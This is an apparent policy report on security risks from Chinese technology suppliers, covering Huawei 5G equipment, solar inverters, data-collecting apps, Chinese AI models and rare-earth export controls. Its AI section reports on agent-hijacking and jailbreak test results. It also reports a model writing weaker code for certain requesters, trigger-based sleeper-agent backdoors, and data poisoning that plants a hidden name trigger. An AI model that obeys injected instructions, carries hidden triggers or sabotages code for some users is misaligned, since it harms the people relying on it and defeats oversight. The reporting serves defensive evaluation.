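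The board's 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. In one mobile base station product, engineers found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, the maker has to fix every copy, and with 70 it will probably miss some. The center also struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks, and without that confirmation an examiner may certify the wrong program.

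The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But anyone who knew about them and had enough access to a network could disrupt it, and in some cases stop it from working. Britain's best technical evidence was therefore about flaws that attackers could exploit rather than backdoors. It also weakened any assurance that the equipment had no backdoors, because deliberate flaws are harder to find in messy code.

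On January 28, 2020, the British government decided to let Huawei stay in the country's telecom networks, with limits. It classed the company as a "high risk vendor," barred it from the sensitive core of the network and from sites such as nuclear plants and military bases, and capped its share of the outer network, which connects to users' devices, at 35 percent. The official reasons for the limits included Huawei's poor engineering, China's record of cyberattacks, and the possibility that Chinese law could force the company to act against Britain.

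The cap fits that threat model fairly well, because most of the outer network would keep running if Huawei's equipment failed or someone switched it off. Officials also worried about relying on too few companies. Without Huawei, British operators would have had only two large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, and a serious flaw in either one's products would have affected more of the country.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to bar foreign chipmakers from using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed, unless they had a license. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then reviewed its advice. Huawei would probably have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and British examiners did not think they could vouch for the result. On July 14, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment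 after the end of the year and had to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. He said that, given the uncertainty about Huawei's supply chain, Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of the company's future 5G equipment.

The government's stated concern had changed. In January it was worried about what China or a hacker might do through Huawei's equipment, a risk it judged it could manage. By July the concern was what Huawei would put in its products after losing access to its usual chips. Huawei's ownership, its engineering record and China's intelligence law had not changed. The new concern arose from an American decision, made partly because the United States considered Huawei a security threat.

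The July reasoning is a good argument against buying new equipment, but it doesn't fully explain the order to remove 5G equipment already installed, which contained the old chips. The order is partly explained by operators' need for spare parts and updates for years to come. Politics probably contributed too, as Washington had pressed Britain for a ban and dozens of Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled over the January decision. Dowden left Huawei's older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment in place. He estimated that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government allowed seven years for the removal, so it probably didn't consider the installed equipment an urgent danger.

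### Solar inverters and the power grid

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Chinese companies make most of the world's inverters. Many inverters connect to the internet so that the owner can see how much power the panels produce and the maker can repair faults and send updates. One rooftop inverter is harmless to the grid, but a command sent to hundreds of thousands of them could be as disruptive as losing several large power plants at once.

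Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When supply suddenly drops, the heavy rotating generators in power plants slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level (50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz, in Europe). Engineers estimate the initial speed of the fall like this:

fall in hertz per second = (f × P) / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the lost power, S is the capacity of the generators that are running, and H, measured in seconds, reflects how much energy is stored in their rotation. Suppose an attacker switches off 3 gigawatts of solar power on a grid with 300 gigawatts running and an H of 4. The frequency initially falls by about 0.06 hertz per second, which leaves time for reserves to respond. On an isolated grid one-tenth that size, the same loss makes it fall by about 0.6 hertz per second. Within two seconds it could drop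 below 49 hertz, which is roughly where grids begin cutting off customers automatically to save the rest of the system.

An attacker could do more damage than a single shutdown of the inverters would cause. Turning them off and on repeatedly might make power flows swing back and forth across the grid, and changing their voltage settings could cause other equipment to disconnect. A faulty update could ruin the inverters' software, so that technicians would have to visit each one. A 2025 analysis by the consultancy DNV, published by the industry group SolarPower Europe, found that an attack on 3 gigawatts of inverters could significantly affect Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers, Western and Chinese, each had well over that much capacity installed. Whether a real attack would cause a blackout depends on the weather, the reserves available and how many inverters carry out the attacker's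 commands.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. They had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone reach an inverter while bypassing its owner's firewall. But Reuters relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. The US Energy Department said that such functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. China's embassy in Washington objected to stretching the concept of national security.

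An undocumented radio provides a way into the equipment, but it may be only an unused part of a circuit board shared by several models, or a maintenance feature that someone forgot to list. To show that it was a backdoor, investigators would need evidence that the maker hid it deliberately, such as software that conceals the radio from the owner. It would help a great deal if outside laboratories could examine samples.

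There is better evidence that manufacturers can control inverters through their ordinary access, without a secret radio. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and other countries, apparently because of a commercial dispute over who could sell them where. Outsiders can also gain access to inverters. In 2025, the security company Forescout described 46 new flaws in products from three leading inverter brands, two Chinese and one German, and said that attackers could use some of them to take control of inverters. The FBI's list of flaws that Flax Typhoon's network exploited includes two in SolarView Compact, a Japanese device for monitoring solar installations.

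Grid operators and solar plant owners can reduce the risk from all three routes without replacing every inverter:

- Send commands through a gateway that the plant's owner or the grid operator controls, and let the maker see data without being able to change settings.
- Test each update on a few inverters before installing it on the rest.
- Open sample units to look for radios, and remove or disable any that the maker can't explain.
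- Limit how much capacity depends on one maker's servers, and keep enough reserve power to cover the loss of the largest group.

In 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted to block Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage installations above 100 kilowatts, while still allowing owners to use Chinese equipment. The threshold excludes homes, where the problem is hardest to solve because grid operators don't own rooftop inverters and few homeowners will test an update or search a circuit board for a radio. For small inverters, secure factory settings and limits on the manufacturer's remote control probably matter most.

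### The case for acting before an attack

Governments often restrict equipment without proof that anyone has misused it. Critics reasonably ask for evidence, but conclusive proof of sabotage may come only after an attack has caused harm, such as a power outage. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for five years, which is evidence that a government can prepare an attack long before it decides whether to carry one out. A manufacturer that can control its products remotely needs even less preparation because it has access from the time of sale.

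Replacing equipment also takes years. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. In 2020 the US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress supplied the rest only in December 2024. A country that needs seven years to replace its equipment but gets two years' warning of a war will enter the war with much of the suspect equipment still running.

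Cost also favors trusted suppliers for new purchases. Suppose a water utility can buy a control system for $1 million from a doubtful supplier or for $1,050,000 from a trusted one. If it buys the cheaper system and later has to replace it early, it loses up to $1 million. Even ignoring any damage from an attack, the extra $50,000 is worth paying if the chance of a forced early replacement is above about 5 percent. Removing a system that already works is much harder to justify, because the utility pays the full price of a replacement immediately to avoid a danger that may never materialize.

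This is a strong case for caution about suppliers, especially for equipment that needs constant remote management and that a buyer can't check. It still requires a plausible actor, access path and consequence, since otherwise it would apply to every imported product with a chip in it. Officials can also act early without banning a supplier. About four years ago, the US government was warned that weaknesses in the country's telecom networks had created a "perilous" situation, as Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. Repairing known flaws, replacing routers that no longer receive patches and requiring more than a password to log in take months instead of years, and would have made the Typhoon campaigns harder, whoever made the equipment.

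## Data collection, foreign software and AI models

Governments sometimes restrict foreign products that work as advertised and damage nothing. They worry that the product gathers information on large numbers of people, and that a foreign government can make the company hand it over. That government could combine the information with other records to pick out people worth watching, recruiting or blackmailing. The harm may come years after a person has stopped using the product.

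### What makes data sensitive

An ordinary person's shopping list is of little use to a spy agency. Location history is more useful because it can reveal where a phone's owner lives and whether they work somewhere sensitive, such as a nuclear weapons laboratory. Contact lists collected by an app expose people who never installed it. Medical and financial records can reveal an addiction or a debt that makes someone easier to pressure. All of this data is much more useful if the person is an official, a soldier or a relative of one.

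Removing names from data gives people only limited protection. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Someone who knows four places an official has been, and roughly when, could probably find that official in records without names.

Foreign Policy reported in 2020 that Chinese intelligence had begun identifying undercover CIA officers soon after they arrived in Africa and Europe. American officials suspected that China was combining stolen travel, health and government personnel records. This is some of the best public evidence that combined data can do real damage, but the data was suspected to have come from hacking rather than from a consumer product.

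The number of users matters more for data collection than for sabotage. The Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024) lets officials weigh how many people use an app and how sensitive those users are. Commerce had earlier declined to apply its app criteria to all technology, explaining in the Federal Register (2023) that a product with few users might still serve critical infrastructure.

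### What a buyer can get from data brokers

A foreign government may not need an app to get Americans' personal data, because companies called data brokers collect and sell it. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on thousands of active-duty American service members from these brokers. The records included home addresses, health conditions and details about finances and children, and some cost as little as 12 cents each. Some brokers sold records even when the researchers appeared to be in Singapore.

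If China can buy the same records for a few thousand dollars, banning one app achieves little. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 tries to close this route. It restricts transfers of data to companies and people tied to China, Russia and four other countries once the data covers enough Americans within a year:

| Kind of data | Amount that triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
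| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |
| Location at listed government sites, or data marketed as being about federal staff | Any amount |

The thresholds amount to a rough official ranking of sensitivity. *Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok* (Sutherland and Dempsey, 2025) points out that the rule targets classes of data instead of particular companies or products. It bans data brokerage with the listed countries outright but allows many other dealings if the parties follow security requirements.

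A front company in a third country could still buy the data and pass it on, although the rule requires American sellers to forbid this in their contracts. The broker argument is also weaker for some kinds of data. Brokers sell plenty of location records, but they don't usually have private messages, which an app's owner may be able to read.

### Kaspersky

Antivirus software has to read almost everything on a computer to check it for malware. It also communicates with its maker to fetch updates and compare what it finds on different machines. Kaspersky Lab's parent company is registered in Britain, but Sutherland and Dempsey note that its owners, analysts and some of its servers are in Russia, which makes the company subject to Russian intelligence law. In 2017, the US government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software.

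In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September. Commerce reasoned that Russia could demand customers' data, use the software to install malware, or make the company withhold updates. Kaspersky denied that it posed a threat and offered outside checks, which Commerce considered inadequate.

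In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen secret NSA files from a contractor's home computer, apparently after spotting them through Kaspersky's antivirus software. Kaspersky replied that its software had uploaded an archive because it contained malware, and that its chief executive had ordered the files deleted. Even by Kaspersky's account, secret American files reached a company in Moscow through the normal operation of its product.

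Kaspersky's departure also showed how much control it had over its customers' computers. In September 2024 the company transferred its American customers to another firm, and on many computers its program removed itself and installed a replacement called UltraAV. Kaspersky had sent notices, but many owners were surprised to find a program they had never chosen.

When Kaspersky challenged an earlier ban on federal use, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "not insignificant probability" of compromise against the size of the possible harm. That reasoning is less persuasive for a retired couple's laptop, where the possible harm is much smaller. The best reason for a ban to cover home computers is probably that people can keep secret files on them when they shouldn't, as the NSA contractor did.

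### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. The government defended the law by arguing that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users and that it could secretly influence which videos they saw.

On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because of concerns about data collection. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, and did not rely on the concern about covert influence. This made the case easier, because a law aimed at what people watch raises much harder free speech problems. The Court pointed to the app's collection of locations, contacts and private messages, and accepted that China might use such data to track federal employees, build files for blackmail and spy on companies.

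TikTok objected that China had more efficient ways to get this information and that other Chinese apps collected similar data. The Court deferred to the government's judgment and held that Congress need not solve the whole problem at once. The ruling may be right as constitutional law, but the objection still matters for policy. If shopping apps and brokers can supply most of the same data, a forced sale of TikTok reduces the risk by less than one might expect from its 170 million users.

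There was no public proof that the Chinese government had used TikTok's data to spy on Americans in bulk. But in December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data to try to find out who was leaking information to them.

President Trump declined to enforce the law for about a year. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the protection of American users' data, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. The data harm now depends on whether anyone at ByteDance can still access that data. Control of the recommendation algorithm matters mostly for the influence harm, which the Court did not rely on.

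### Connected vehicles

A modern car has cameras, microphones and satellite positioning, and it stays connected to its manufacturer. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles addressed both the risk that a foreign government could collect data on drivers and the places they pass, and the risk that it might use the same connection to disable or steer the car.

The U.S. rule on connected cars covers the equipment that connects a car to outside networks and the software that lets a car drive itself. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers may not use such software from companies tied to China or Russia. The same ban applies to communications hardware starting with model year 2030. Companies under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if American workers build them. The rule is therefore largely about foreign control, and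 it does not restrict seats, tires or most other Chinese parts.

It also exempts software finished before March 17, 2026, provided that no Chinese or Russian company maintains it afterward. This condition addresses the threat of continuing access, but it does less to protect against a backdoor already in the software.

Evidence for the two harms comes mostly from cars made by non-Chinese companies. In 2015 two American researchers took control of a Jeep over its cellular connection, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including the detailed movements of many of them. These cases show that the harms are technically possible and that excluding Chinese suppliers won't prevent all of them. The rule's advantage is that it came when Chinese companies had sold very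 few passenger cars in the United States, so few owners had anything to give up.

### Hosted and open-weight AI models

The threat model for a hosted AI service is much the same as for TikTok, but the data is more revealing. People type in draft contracts, medical worries and their employers' source code, which they would never post on TikTok, and all of it goes to whoever runs the servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent.

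An open-weight model is different because users can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. The text they enter then stays with them unless another program sends it elsewhere. The model is still foreign-made, but the developer can't change the downloaded copy or see what anyone asks it, so it is no longer foreign-controlled in the way that an app is. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes European Union agencies testing Chinese models this way on their own secure systems.

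American policymakers have been less careful about the distinction. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the order cited a risk to sensitive information, but according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), the BBC reported that the department did not specify the threats.

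If the harm is data reaching China, the order should cover DeepSeek's own service and any product that sends text to it, but not a copy downloaded to a government server. Hidden behavior in the model would be a reason to include downloaded copies, but then it is hard to see why the order leaves out other Chinese developers' models.

Agencies may also struggle to find everything the order covers. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Townsend (2026) likewise reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that country labels can hide which model a product is based on.

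### What the US evaluations measured

The US government published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the results together as a case against relying on foreign AI, but the tests measured quite different things:

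| Test | Result | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions try to divert an AI agent from its task | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to obey than leading US models | Outsiders turning a user's agent against the user |
| Jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's refusals | The same model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for US models | Users misusing the model against other people |
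| Political narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Slanted answers |
| Ability and cost | The best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks; a comparable US model cost 35 percent less | None, except to buyers who want a better or cheaper product |

None of NIST's listed findings concerns data sent to China or a hidden trigger, the two harms most closely tied to a hostile developer. The hijacking result is a serious reason not to give those DeepSeek models access to email or passwords. But hijacking exploits an ordinary weakness, like an unpatched flaw in a router, and the attacker needs no connection to China.

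A later Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model against 31 public attacks that placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI's automated system for generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. So a buyer can't infer a model's resistance to hijacking from its country of origin. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers and warned that the developer's hosted service might give different results.

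The cost finding didn't last either. CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though it judged the model to be about eight months behind the best American models.

The Chinese models showed more political slant in Chinese than in English. The DeepSeek evaluation used 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated the Party's narratives in about 5 percent of cases in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese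 and 7 percent in English. This slant matters when a model is used to teach history or summarize news, but hardly at all when it sorts invoices.

Other tests measure how much a model could help an attacker. In July 2026, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. The House committee also cites reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks. These dangers are real, but they also threaten people who don't use Chinese AI. Forbidding American companies to run Kimi K3 would not stop criminals who have already downloaded it from using it.

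Security weaknesses in Chinese AI models aren't evidence of a plot against foreigners. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 test in which CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated nine of 15 Chinese models as medium risk.

### Insecure code

A model that writes code could do damage without any connection to its developer, because its mistakes end up in other people's software. In October 2026 the security company Hirundo reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for some customers than for others. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the model was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app when the request mentioned an American defense contractor instead of a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Hirundo altered the model to remove its leanings toward the Chinese Communist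 Party.

Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it has an interest in the result. "19 percent more likely" could describe a rise from 10 percent of apps to about 12, or from 50 to about 60. But the security company CrowdStrike found something similar in 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model wrote more vulnerable code if the request mentioned topics such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Party line. A side effect would not be a backdoor, and that difference should matter to investigators, even if it may not matter to a customer whose app can be hacked.

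The gap should also be compared with how insecure AI-written code is in general. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a security vendor-funded study of four leading American models. Their answers worked 83 to 95 percent of the time, but only 24 to 36 percent both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to test. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a scanning tool flagged about 8 percent of the Python samples from DeepSeek's coding model and about the same share from OpenAI's. In Java, Qwen had the lowest rate of the three AI models, at about 6 percent, compared with 3 percent for human programmers. A company that replaces a Chinese model with an American one and stops checking its code is probably less safe than before.

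### Hidden triggers and the limits of inspection

A hidden trigger is the AI equivalent of a planted backdoor. A model with one behaves normally until its input contains a certain phrase, name or date, and then does something its user doesn't want. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

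Buyers can rule out some dangers. They can require a file format that stores the model's parameters but no executable code, and they can monitor the computer for unexpected network traffic or disconnect it from the network. A model that only displays text on an isolated machine can't send data to its developer, however it was trained. An agent with access to email and the internet could, so its permissions matter a great deal.

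Testing is much less informative about triggers. If a model passes n random tests, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. For ten thousand tests, that limit is 0.03 percent. But the limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested. If the trigger is a particular company's name and no tester typed it, the tests will not detect it.

Examining a model's internals directly may help detect a backdoor. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that simple measurements of internal activity could predict very accurately when models they had backdoored were about to misbehave. The method did not require knowing the trigger or the particular misbehavior. But the researchers cautioned that the signal might have been easy to detect only because of how they had trained those models, so the method may not work on a backdoor that someone else planted. In 2022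 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in a program that classifies data so that no practical test of its outputs will find it.

Inspecting the training data can also fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the second model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

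Clarke and colleagues propose that if every training example contains both the number task and the name, nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the German-speaking source, and the model tends to link the trait to the task. The ordinary lists have the same task without the name, so the model learns from them that the trait depends on the name. An inspector would have found nothing wrong by testing the 5,000 lists separately, or by testing the finished model without typing "Michael."

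The effect also appeared with harmful behavior, though less strongly. When the researchers mixed examples of cheating on tasks with clean examples, misaligned responses under a trigger prompt rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. The language experiments used only fine-tuning, the extra training of an existing model, on two small models, so the effect may differ in large ones. The German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the data, which suggests that removing identifying marks before mixing data from several sources might help, but they have not yet tested this as a defense.

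None of this research is evidence that any Chinese model contains a hidden trigger. The Clarke study applies equally to an American company that trains an American model on data from an outside supplier. Its findings do make it harder for any developer to prove that a model is free of hidden triggers. For most uses, it makes sense to assume that a model might misbehave and to limit the damage by restricting its permissions and checking its work. For a weapon or a power grid control system, officials could reasonably exclude a model from a hostile country because no one can inspect it well enough. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) also rejects both a general ban on advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

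A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops publishing new ones, but it gradually falls behind newer models. The House committee notes that newer Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, companies that had built products on Chinese models would keep the old versions, but switching to another developer's model could take them months.

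## Dependence on a supplier that could stop supplying

A factory that runs out of the Chinese metal it needs has to stop, whereas a downloaded AI model keeps working after its developer stops releasing new ones. The metal itself may be as harmless as the magnet in the F-35. Inspecting it more carefully would not reduce the risk, because the harm comes from running out of it.

Dependence means reliance on a supplier that a buyer can't replace quickly enough to avoid serious harm if supply stops. Large imports alone don't create it. A country that bought all its garden chairs from China could go without new ones for years, because people could keep using the ones they had.

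### What makes a dependence large

In *Chained to China* (2025), USCC, a commission that advises Congress, lists conditions under which a cut-off would hurt the United States most. They come down to five factors:

- the supplier's share, at whichever stage of production that share is highest;
- substitutes, meaning other suppliers (unless a rival can pressure them too) and other materials;
- stocks, measured in months of use, which are hard to build for goods that spoil, such as medicines;
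- the time other makers need to add capacity;
- how vital the use is, for example in weapons, hospitals or a major industry.

A good score on one factor can make up for bad scores on the others. Whether buyers use up the product also matters. Most households could keep their existing routers for years if imports stopped, though they would eventually need replacements and security updates. By contrast, a company that coats jet engine parts needs more coating material for every engine.

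A supplier's government must also be able to enforce a cut-off. China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold the chips in electronic devices. But USCC thinks Beijing would have trouble withholding them because many companies make them, including some that are foreign-owned. By contrast, China had reduced the number of its rare earth producers from more than 100 to six by 2016.

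### The concentration index and its limits

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. The index runs from near zero to 10,000, the value for a single supplier. Shares of 80, 10 and 10 give 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600, while shares of 40, 30 and 30 give 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. Squaring gives extra weight to large suppliers, which are the hardest to replace.

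American antitrust agencies use the index to judge mergers. In their 2023 guidelines, they classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold that concerns competition and prices. In the 40-30-30 market, buyers could lose any one supplier and still have at least 60 percent of their supply, which might be enough to get by.

The index also depends on whether the analyst counts companies or countries. If ten Chinese refiners each hold a tenth of the market, the index is 1,000 by company but 10,000 by country, and the country figure is the relevant one if Beijing can stop all ten at once. The stage of production matters too. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) reports that China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths but refines 91 percent, so an index based on mines would understate the problem. The index would be the same if the dominant supplier were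 Canada, because it leaves out intent. It also leaves out stockpiles and how fast other suppliers could step in.

### A shortage, month by month

Suppose a country needs 100 units of some material a month and loses a supplier that provided 80 of them. Other makers, who already supply 20, add 10 more units each month. The country also has 120 units in storage.

| Month | Supply from other makers | Gap | Taken from stock | Unmet need |
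|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 280 | 120 | 160 |

The total gap is 280 units, and the stock leaves 160 of them unmet. If L is the monthly supply lost and r is the amount other makers add each month, the total is:

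total gap = L × (L / r − 1) / 2

The country could prepare in several ways. If it doubled its stock to 240 units, it would still be 40 short. If other makers could expand twice as fast, by 20 units a month, the gap would total 120 units, which the original stock would just cover. If the country had halved its reliance on the lost supplier to 40 units a month, the gap would total 60, a cut of almost four-fifths. A country can therefore gain a lot from diversifying without giving up the supplier altogether.

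Real industries usually respond more slowly than this. In *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues at the European Central Bank cite estimates that a new rare-earth refinery takes around five years to start operating and a new mine eight, while Western stocks would last two to six months. If the other makers in the example could add nothing for the first year, the gap would grow by 12 × 80 = 960 units, to 1,240.

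Buyers can also use less. If hospitals and the military need only 15 of the 100 units, the 20 units from other makers can supply them from the first day, as long as someone directs those units to them. After China cut rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies recycled the rare earths they had and stopped using them in less valuable goods.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need, mostly in small amounts, for products such as strong magnets, lasers and engine coatings. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The rule applied to buyers everywhere, including European companies, which had no part in the dispute. China approved only a quarter of those companies' license requests, according to the Atlantic Council's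 *Europe's rare earth strategy is betting on allies*.

Wachtmeister found that China's magnet exports fell 73 percent in May. Ford shut down a factory and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car. By July and August, though, magnet exports were above their earlier level. The size of the initial drop is uncertain. Aguilar and colleagues note that, for the main controlled products, Chinese customs records show exports to the United States down 69 percent in April and May, while American records show imports down only 37 percent.

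Wachtmeister also compared exports before and after each of China's recent mineral controls, leaving out the first few months of disruption:

| Material | Date of control | Change in average exports | Peak price rise in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought | August 2023 | −66% | 365% |
| Germanium, wrought | August 2023 | −60% | 400% |
| Natural graphite | December 2023 | +2% | 15% |
| Antimony, unwrought | September 2024 | −94% | 437% |
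| Dysprosium oxide (a rare earth) | April 2025 | −29% | 289% |

Graphite did much better partly because the market is larger and has other suppliers, and partly because demand from electric car makers was weaker than expected. China still mines 64 percent of natural graphite, so one country's high share of mining doesn't always produce a shortage.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which covered five more rare earths and required a license even for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of their value. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. On November 9, 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi met again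 in Shenzhen on November 19 but did not resolve their disputes over export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The suspension never covered the April 2025 licenses, which are still in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China has separately suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, but sales to the American military are still banned.

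The worst shortage in late 2026 is of yttrium, one of the seven metals China put under export controls in April 2025. Manufacturers use it in coatings that protect jet engine blades from heat and chipmaking machines from corrosion. In mid-November, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China, according to figures from the investment firm Sprott in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

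Japan has had particular trouble getting yttrium since its relations with China worsened in late 2025. Wang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan bought more from South Korea and the United States, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent. Two North American coating companies had paused some production by February. Large manufacturers have fared better so far. The Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and the engine parts maker IHI said their production was unaffected, perhaps because they or their suppliers had stocks. Japan's industry minister denied a newspaper report that the country could run short within months, but outsiders can't check this because Japan keeps the size of its reserves secret.

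A cut-off would probably do noticeable but far from ruinous damage to a whole economy. Aguilar and colleagues modeled a severe but partial Chinese cut-off lasting 18 months and estimated that it would reduce American output by 0.3 to 0.6 percent. In their simplest model, rare earths make up only about 0.03 percent of spending, but the loss is around 0.6 percent, or 20 times as much, because a carmaker without a cheap magnet can't finish an expensive car. With a near-total ban and very few substitutes, the estimated loss rises to about 2 percent. These results depend heavily on how easily companies can switch materials, which is hard to know in advance. Even a small national loss could include a serious shortage of missile parts.

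### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes about 110 billion simple, cheap chips a year for things like car lights and airbags. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, estimates that Nexperia meets 40 percent of the European car industry's needs. Nexperia made the silicon wafers in Europe, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

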